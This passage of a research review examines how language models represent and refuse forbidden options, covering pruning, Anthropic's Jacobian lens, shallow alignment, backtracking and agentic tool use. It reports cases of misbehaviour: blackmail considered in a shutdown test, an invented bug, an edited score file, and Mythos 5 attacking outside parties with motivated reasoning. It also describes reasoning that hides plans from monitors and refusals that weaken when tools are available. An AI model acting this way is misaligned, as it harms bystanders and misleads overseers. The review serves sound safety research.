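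Other models show a similar pattern. With the refusal mechanism in place and a five-point limit, pruning cut harmful answers by 92.2% in the Llama chat model and 47.5% in its base version. Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed little separability once the researchers disabled refusal. The Qwen base models fit the pattern less well because they were already separable. They also refused many requests, so the researchers suspect that the models' earlier training included safety examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found related evidence in a small OLMo 2 model, where training on the opening words of refusals partly accounts for the direction that controls refusal.

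### Training the pruned models on harmful examples

To test whether pruning had erased the underlying knowledge, Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers. The models regained much of their ability to write such answers. Thirty examples could hardly have taught them so much about so many subjects, so most of the knowledge probably survived the pruning.

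The recovery was only partial, and StrongREJECT overstated it. The researchers asked Command A to rate from 1 to 10 how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions, beyond what the opening words already provided. Replies from models with the same training but no pruning had a median score of 9, while the pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, an unpruned Llama listed the tool's features in detail. The pruned version gave only a name and a one-sentence description, but StrongREJECT still scored its reply 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model's.

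The pruned models may have lost some knowledge, or 30 examples may have been too few to restore their ability to use it. Either way, a model can keep information about a harmful subject after losing much of its ability to use it to write an answer. This fits evidence that facts a model refuses to state can still be read from its activations.

### A gate and the machinery behind it

Orgad and colleagues write that safety training "builds and calibrates a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities", but they also conclude that it reorganizes the weights on which harmful answers depend. Both can be true if "capabilities" means what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse. The base and chat versions of Llama can both write harmful text, but the chat version does so using weights that are easier to separate from its other abilities.

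The gate could work by early filtering or late vetoing, since disabling either would lead to harmful text. The positions of the layers don't show which it is, because the harmful-writing weights in Llama lie both below and above the five refusal layers, and every layer runs at every token.

The reorganization also fits both explanations. A separate set of weights would be easier to leave idle when a model refuses, as early filtering requires, and it would also give a late veto a more specific target. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know what the weights do during a refusal, but Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on harmful responses.

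Their pruning experiment resembles the test of removing a trace of the answer while leaving refusal alone. Llama refused direct requests more often after pruning, which late vetoing could explain. But it also refused harmless finance questions, which have no forbidden answer. A simpler explanation is that some of the pruned weights favour complying in general.

Orgad and colleagues say they have shown that the weights are necessary for writing harmful answers but not sufficient. Removing them greatly reduces a model's ability to write such answers, but a model that keeps only these weights stops working altogether. Writing a harmful answer also takes the general language abilities that a model uses for everything else.

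Researchers could measure how active these weights are during a refusal, for example by multiplying each weight by its input and comparing the results with those for harmless requests on similar subjects. High activity would not prove that an answer had formed, since the weights cannot produce one by themselves. Low activity would be better evidence for early filtering, but it would not be conclusive. The largest pruned model still wrote harmful text, so other weights can contribute to harmful answers, and a model might represent parts of an answer that it could not write out.

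## Unspoken concepts the model holds while writing something else

A refusal usually consists of a few stock sentences, which reveal little about what else the model had ready to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces a tool that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to write, either immediately or later. The researchers applied it to several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the models read, copied or wrote about something else. They found judgements, plans and objections that never appeared in the replies, and some of these affected what the models wrote.

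### How the Jacobian lens works

An activation in a middle layer affects the final layer at the same token and, through attention, at every later token. Researchers can calculate how much each number in a final-layer activation would change if one number in the middle-layer activation rose slightly. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian, so the tool is called the Jacobian lens.

A table from a single prompt mixes two things: what the activation generally leads the model to write, and how the model happens to use it in that prompt. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over a thousand passages of ordinary text and over all the present and later tokens that an activation could influence. The result is one averaged table *J* for each layer. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own final step:

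word scores = final step applied to (*J* × *h*)

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the final step scores "safe" by the first and "dangerous" by the second. The logit lens applies the final step directly, so it ranks "safe" first for the activation (2, 1). But if the remaining layers tend to swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens's averaged table converts (2, 1) into (1, 2) before the final step, so that lens ranks "dangerous" first.

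In a real model, the lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the top of the list. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can add to the model's activations or remove from them. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of activations researchers can build by adding together a few of these directions in positive amounts. Loosely, a concept is in the J-space when its word ranks near the top of the lens's list.

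Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, the lists often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lists make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly show the next word. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lists moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" across the layers, and the model copied the sentence as normal.

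### Why the lens shows more than a probe

Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples. It ranks words by the effect an activation tends to have on the model's output, averaged over many contexts, so researchers still have to intervene to learn what a concept does in a particular prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues did this by measuring how strongly an activation pointed along the directions for two words, then swapping the two amounts and leaving the rest of the activation alone. When Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap changed the answer to match the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

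They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 questions, they computed a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space readings at their original values.

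A word can rank high on the list without affecting the model's reply. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, with Victor Hugo replacing García Márquez, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and spotted the French sentence.

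The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". It lists concepts without showing how they fit together, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, and most of the processing happens outside it. The lens could easily miss a plan with many steps.

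To read longer words, the researchers averaged the activations that occur just before the model would write a given word. This variant reads "blackmail" as a whole, but users have to choose the words in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the steps towards it.

### Judging a dose of Tylenol before the question

In one experiment, a user says they have taken Tylenol and all their pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Gurnee and colleagues read the activations at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user has asked for anything. They compared a finished Claude model with its base model.

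| Model | Top words after 1,000 mg | Top words after 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| After alignment training | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |
| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, the danger words appear in the base model's J-space only once it starts writing its reply. Both models therefore represent the danger, but the trained model does so at an earlier token. The pattern was similar in ten prompts in which users innocently described other hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. It also appeared in nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, where words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high before the reply.

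These results agree with the evidence that models recognize harmful requests as they read them. But words such as "dangerous" describe the situation, so they are signs that the model recognizes the harm, not that it represents an answer internally.

Another set of seven prompts is more like refusal. Each asked the model to think of an item from some category but not reveal it yet. While the trained model read the instruction, the item it later named already ranked at or near the top of the list, which typically didn't happen in the base model. In a related test, Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. Swapping its stored choice from "Soccer" to "Rugby" changed its answer to rugby, so that choice determined the reply. A model can evidently settle on a specific answer and hold it back for a while. But seven prompts are few, and in all of them the model is supposed to give the answer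 later, whereas a model that refuses a request never gives it.

### Telling a model not to think about something

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no instruction, which psychologists call the white bear effect. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models by telling them to concentrate on a topic or ignore it while copying an unrelated sentence. Without any instruction, the topic almost never reached the top of the list. When the models were told to concentrate on the topic, it reached the top on a substantial share of trials. When they were told to ignore it, it got there much less often, but still sometimes did.

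A follow-up with more phrasings suggests that much of this comes from simply naming the topic. Mentioning the topic without any instruction brought it to the top on most trials, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. "Do not think about X" left it at roughly the same level as a mention. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant to the task brought it well below that level in every model. These results held for named topics and arithmetic problems, but a third task, silently counting the characters in a line, followed a different pattern.

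The prohibition therefore doesn't remove a concept that the prompt has already introduced. This matters for refusals because a harmful request names its own subject. A model refusing a request about identity theft might have "identity" and "theft" in its J-space just because the user mentioned them, whether it filters forbidden actions early or vetoes them late.

The researchers then looked at what else appeared when suppression failed. They told the trained model and the base model to think, or not to think, about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both models copied it perfectly, and the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial. When the models were told not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials in the trained model and 17% in the base model. "Damn" reached the top five in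 82% of trials in the trained model and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared in either model when they were told to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a trace of the model assessing its own thinking, but acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. A comparison with successful suppressions would help to decide, but this experiment produced hardly any because the model failed to suppress the concept almost every time.

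### An objection that the model does not write

The J-space can also contain words that conflict with the reply the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. Where it had a clear preference, they wrote the opening of its reply so that it chose the other option. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. It was much weaker in the base model, and also when the opening chose the option Sonnet 4.5 preferred, gave a fictional person an implausible preference, or stated a false fact.

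The model almost never stated the objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had originally rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case, it wrote only that it had no preferences. But with false facts and implausible preferences, it nearly always corrected the mistake or stopped, and argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

In a late veto, an objection suppresses a forbidden option. Here the objection did not change the reply, so a concept that opposes what the model is writing can appear in the J-space without changing the text. The researchers measured "BUT" without intervening on it, so they did not test whether it came close to changing the reply, for instance by strengthening it until the model objected in its reply.

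### Needing a concept in order to avoid it

One experiment on Claude directly tests whether a model has to represent an answer to avoid giving it. It adapts a psychological test in which people must deliberately avoid the response that comes most readily to mind. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the search for the J-space, recommended this in their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

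Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe, and kept the 63 items on which the model reliably did both. They then removed the direction for the implied concept, here "France", from either the early or the late part of the J-space's range of layers.

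Removing the France direction from the late layers made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions, as expected if those layers prepare the next word. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to write "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing an equal amount of another country's direction raised the error rate only slightly.

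The early representation of France therefore helped the model avoid the word. This matches one outcome that late vetoing predicts for a refusal, in which removing the trace of the answer weakens a block that responds to it. It also shows that such a trace can be necessary for a block but not for the answer, since the model could still name France by other means.

The experiment shows that a Claude model can use its representation of a specific answer to keep that answer out of its reply. The result does not transfer directly to harmful requests, because the instruction made the model identify the country in order to exclude it, while a refusal does not have to involve a specific answer.

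### Strategic concepts in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to tests in which a model might behave badly. In one, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, and the emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, "leverage", "scandal" and the fragment "black" appeared in the J-space. At the shutdown announcement, the J-space included "threat" and "survival". Just before the reply, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". The words "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early in the prompt.

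The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. To find out whether awareness of the test contributed to this, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", at every position in the prompt and reply. In 3% of runs, down from 71%, the model then wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. It attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%, and declined in most of the others, usually on ethical grounds.

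They conclude that awareness of being tested was one cause of the good behaviour. They do not report removing a similar number of unrelated words for comparison, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model. As with the ablation of refusal, the model may also have composed a plan that it had never started in the ordinary runs. "Leverage" was present in the ordinary runs, but it also describes what the emails contain. To find out whether it was part of a plan, researchers could remove "leverage" and "threatening" along with the signs of a test and see whether the blackmail attempts disappear again.

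In several other tests, the concept accompanied something that the model actually did:

- Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its own text contained any word about deception.
- The same model, asked to improve a system's performance score, edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.
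- Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results and left them out of its reply without explanation. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" had appeared while it read them.

These are individual cases that the researchers picked from safety tests, so they don't show how often the lens would detect such behaviour. More systematic evidence comes from models that Anthropic researchers trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were strongly active at the start of its replies, but they hardly ever were in a version without that training. The words were already active after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating, before it received any reward for cheating.

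The other model had a hidden aim of pleasing the automatic judges that score replies in training, and it believed these judges had certain biases. The concepts "reward" and "bias" were present at the start of its replies regardless of the request, even when a user asked for 17 times 23, much like "female" in the model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide its user's gender. Such a signal may reveal a disposition, but it can't show that the model considered a particular forbidden act in a given reply.

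Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all harmful planning passes through the J-space. Some misbehaviour may be so well practised that it runs outside the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did.

### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If models reason with concepts they are ready to put into words, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts in it, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

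The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each, and stopped it at a random point. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model itself wrote the reflections that answered these questions, guided by twenty principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values Claude should have. The researchers removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflections, not on the work before them. In later tests, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it wrote no reflections.

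In the first test, researchers gave the model 27 long transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress summary. The second used 100 short scenarios that gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive instruction, such as overstating legal risks to earn larger fees. Another model graded the replies from 0 for open admission or disclosure to 1 for full deception. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. The researchers then removed the directions for these concepts, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

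| Test | Original model | After reflection training | Original model, concepts removed | Trained model, concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after inventing a bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role with a deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the concepts undid nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the original model. The second result is weaker. Removing the concepts also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model's advantage over it fell only from 0.33 to 0.25 points. Most of that improvement therefore seems to depend on something else.

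The training examples contained no honest summaries, so the method changed the behaviour by changing which principles the model was ready to state. At least in the first test, these concepts caused the honesty and did not just accompany it, which makes this some of the better evidence that an unspoken norm can guide a model. The researchers did not look for traces of the false summary, so it is still unclear whether the norm keeps the model from considering a false summary or suppresses one it has already considered.

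### Presence without competition

A live candidate has to compete to determine the output, so it matters whether concepts in the J-space compete with one another. The neuroscientific theory predicts that they do. It holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which many specialized parts of the brain can read. Information either enters fully or not at all, and one piece can keep another out.

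Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a close functional counterpart of this workspace and say its contents include "covert thoughts". In their first draft, they objected that the study had not shown all-or-none entry and that holding about 25 concepts at once was far above human capacity. Anthropic's researchers then ran further tests, including one in which they ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the inputs for two countries. The activation reflected the mixture in early layers, but from about the layer where the J-space begins, it was usually close to one country or the other.

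In another test, the model read lists of unrelated words. At any point, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far, with one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results suggest a system with limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, so it is informed opinion rather than an independent replication.

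The evidence is mixed on whether concepts compete. When the model was told to hold two topics in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared in the J-space at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When one task was to solve an arithmetic problem, its answer and the other topic rarely appeared at the same token. The model copied the sentence correctly even with citrus fruits or the number seven in the J-space. Concepts can therefore be present together without competing with each other or with the words the model is writing.

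The concept in another experiment is much more likely to be a candidate. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space as the rhyme for the next line before writing it, and ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it. "Fight" was present without intervention, was specific to one continuation, and helped determine the output. "Dangerous" in the Tylenol example was also present without intervention but describes the topic, and "leverage" in the blackmail test could be either a topic or part of a plan.

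### The refusal experiment that the study leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues do not report using the lens to look for the answer to a harmful request that a model refuses. Such a test would need a request whose answer begins with a single recognizable word that the user has not mentioned. If a user asked which document to obtain first for identity theft, for example, that word might be "passport". Researchers would look for it at the markers before the reply, where the decision to refuse becomes readable.

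The subject alone might bring up the word "passport", so finding it would not be enough. It would help to compare the harmful request with a harmless question on the same subject that has a different answer, such as which document a victim should replace first, and with the same harmful request after ablating the refusal direction. If "passport" ranks equally high with and without the ablation, and higher than it does after the harmless question, that would suggest the model prepares the answer whether or not it refuses. Removing the word in a run that ends in refusal would then show whether the refusal changes, as the avoidance of "France" did.

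If the word never appears, the result would be harder to interpret. Models are trained heavily to refuse blatant requests, so both the refusal and whatever it blocks may run outside the J-space. Unusual or borderline requests might be a better place to start, because models have had less practice with them. Anthropic has released the code for the lens and a demonstration on openly published models, so other researchers could run these tests on models whose refusal directions are already known.

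## Forbidden options in written reasoning and in actions taken with tools

The Jacobian lens shows what a model is ready to write at a single token. A model can also consider an option and then drop it over many tokens, and part of that process is visible in the text it writes. The evidence on this longer process starts with the opening words of a reply.

### How much of the reply alignment training changes

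In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that chat models differ from the base models they came from mostly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B opened with a stock refusal phrase on about 96% of 330 such requests. That opening prevents most harmful replies. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text starting with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

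To compare the models token by token, the researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. With *p* for the chat model and *q* for the base model,

KL = Σ *p*(token) × log(*p*(token) / *q*(token))

On a set of harmful answers written by another model, the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's far more at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

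Training can produce this pattern because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

probability of the answer = probability of its first token × probability of the rest, given the first token

Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of producing the first token of a harmful answer, and a 0.9 probability of producing the rest once it has started. The whole answer has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe, yet it would nearly always finish a harmful answer it had begun. Qi and colleagues argue that training encourages this shortcut of making only the start of a harmful answer unlikely. People who write example replies don't refuse halfway through a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which hardly ever begin harmfully once the model has learned to refuse.

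The competition at the first token of such a refusal could be between little more than two ways to open the response, with no instructions prepared to follow either. Comparing output probabilities can't show what happens across the layers at that token.

Later training methods have extended the effect. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples, half of which contained a harmful answer that turns into a refusal within 100 tokens. When the researchers began a reply with harmful text, the original model continued with harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the length of that text. The retrained model did so less than 5% of the time, with little loss in general helpfulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard DPO in three models. Staged training suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times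 as much as standard DPO in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Models seem to have the information they would need to stop late in a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless replies become easier to tell apart in the activations as the reply gets longer. But the signal is weak at the reply's own tokens and becomes clear only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Similarly, the earlier findings showed that the decision to refuse becomes readable at the markers before a reply. A model may be able to detect that its own text is harmful without anything in an ordinary reply prompting it to act on that.

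### Training a model to retract what it has written

Some researchers train models to catch their own unsafe text. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that has started an unsafe reply can produce a special reset token and start again. The software deletes everything up to that token before the user sees the reply. The model can still read the deleted text while it writes the new reply, which may help it avoid the same content. The second attempt was almost always safe.

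A full reset discards several pages even when only one sentence is at fault. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model go back to any point in its reply and replace what follows, and developers can set how readily it does so for each safety policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model first names the kind of violation and then specifies how far to step back. Methods that use a reset usually leave the harmful passage out of the training score, so that the model learns to react to such text without learning to write it.

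These models are designed to reject a forbidden option after it has already determined the output for a while. A separately trained response then cancels it. These models could be used to test interpretability tools, because researchers know that a harmful answer was there and at which token the model gave it up. A method that can't find the answer just before the model retracts it is unlikely to find one in a model that refuses from the first word.

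### Where a reasoning model settles on refusal

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before replying, and a refusal could form anywhere in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five replies from each chain, then scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

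They then compared how much the scores varied across all replies to a request and across replies that followed a single chain of thought. If every reply that follows one chain scores 0 and every reply that follows another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0 within each chain and 0.5 for the request. The outcome would then depend on which chain the model happened to write. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the remaining standard deviation was only 0.003.

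Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains of thought after each sentence and had the model finish them ten times, to find the point at which the outcome is settled. They used 32 requests on which the chain clearly made the difference. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. On a request about identity theft, a chain that began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" averaged a score of 0.98 over 15 attempts, while one that began by observing that "someone is asking me" how to do it scored 0.00. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model trained on R1's output.

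In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to recall safety policies and reason about them before replying. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that a request about an illegal drug laboratory was disallowed content and referred to the relevant policy. This written reasoning shows recognition of harm but contains no draft of the answer.

Refusal also seems less concentrated inside these models. Ablating a refusal direction made all four comply more often, but less reliably than it does in chat models. Their scores on harmless reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30%.

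### Routes that models name and then drop

A model can refuse a request, or it can accept a permitted task but reject a forbidden way of doing it. The second case is easier to see in its written reasoning, because a model working on a long task often lists its possible next steps.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied how often and why models drop such a step. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then put eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Each challenge gave the model an authorized target and a summary of failed attempts, so attacking an outside party was a tempting shortcut. All eight models often looked into an outside party. The table shows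 how often they went through with an attack and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
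| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same record, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack not to work. Stopping counts as a veto here only if the model stops because the attack is wrong or unauthorized. In one run, Opus 5 called the route "categorically out of scope and not something I will do."

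The counts of reasons are rough because Opus 5 classified the transcripts, including its own, and many mixed several reasons or were hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues call the results indicative.

Thinking about harm did not always stop a model from attacking. In a replay of the July incident, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some models dropped a plan against one party because of such harm and later attacked another. Similarly, the unspoken "BUT" that Anthropic's researchers found in the J-space was an objection that did not stop the model.

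OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often two of its models thought about contacting other AI agents, unprompted, while working on very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about this in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra considered it in under 4% and arguably tried it in 0.2%, so it usually did not act on the idea. The card also includes tests by the AI Security Institute on a set of runs likely to elicit violations. Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning in every one of these runs, but still often exceeded them.

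### What a written rejection proves

A forbidden option that a model writes down and then rejects is the clearest available sign of late vetoing. The option is specific and can be read without a probe. The model produces it without outside intervention and can attend to it when generating every later token.

A forbidden route named in a model's reasoning may still not be a live candidate, because a model can mention a route without being at all likely to take it. The sentence-by-sentence method of Yamaguchi and colleagues could separate these cases. Researchers would have the model continue many times from the point where it first names the route, and again from just after it rejects it. If the route was a live candidate, a good share of the runs from the first point should take it, but few from the second. If almost no runs take it even from the first point, the choice was already settled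 before the model wrote the rejection.

Written reasoning can also misstate what drives the choice. In the Llama model, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, so any deliberation after it had little effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the person it was attacking was real, it often argued that the person was simulated, citing evidence that doesn't support this, such as the person's use of AI coding tools. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had little information about the training.

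As researchers added evidence that the target was a real outsider, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm, but it attacked in every run anyway. When its notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

A model's decision to reject a forbidden option may also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

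### When the reasoning never mentions the option

If a forbidden route never appears in the text, the model may not have considered it, may have rejected it between one layer and the next, or may have considered it at length without writing it down. The last possibility is realistic because, in the J-space experiments, concepts that never appeared in the text sometimes affected what the model did.

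Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer considering cheating, or by cheating as before and leaving the plan out of its reasoning. Scoring replies has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model equally whether it never considers a forbidden action or considers and suppresses it. Scoring the reasoning also removes text that might have shown which of these the model was doing.

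OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, but it found that the reasoning reveals much less than that of earlier models. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. This control increased during reinforcement learning, in step with the model's ability to complete tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI has ruled out architecture changes as the cause with some confidence, but is still looking for the actual cause. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

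OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day in September, reports that the worrying results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra broke restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Given these findings, the fall from 43% to under 4% in thoughts about contacting other agents may partly reflect a model that writes down less of what it considers. But Astra's actions also changed. In the same set of hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on forbidden systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. That is good evidence that the model's behavior changed, but it can't show whether Astra still considers attacking forbidden systems before deciding not to.

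### Refusal when the model can act

Models increasingly act through tools, which are functions they call with a structured command to do things like send an email or change a file. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal works the same way when models use tools. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions. In one, the model simply had a conversation. In another, they showed it tools that would carry out the request but told it to reply in ordinary English. In a third, they told it to use the tools.

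| Model | Refusals in conversation | Tools visible, reply in English | Instructed to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

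Refusals fell in every model, by about 16 to 84 percentage points. A system prompt encouraging the model to act as an agent made little difference without tools. Just showing the models the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the final drop. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers used another model to judge conversations but judged tool use by checking for the relevant commands.

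The models' activations still carried information about which requests were harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from conversations, by difference-in-means, and applied it to the prompts with tools. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers read the activations just before the reply, where earlier work found that the signal partly reflects the decision to refuse. But refusal can't fully explain the result, because Llama 3.1 8B refused only 9.6% of harmful requests when told to use the tools, and the direction still ranked them correctly 81% of the time.

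In conversation, the models refused even requests that scored low on the harm direction, but with tools they mostly refused only those above a higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The harm signal also depended on partly different neurons in each setting. In seven of the eight models, ablating the neurons most specific to one setting weakened the harm signal there more than ablating the neurons most specific to the other did. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose architecture sends tokens through different sub-networks and doesn't suit the method.

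A more lenient filter would explain this, and so would a veto that needs a stronger reason when the harmful action is close at hand. The researchers did not look for the action itself in the activations.

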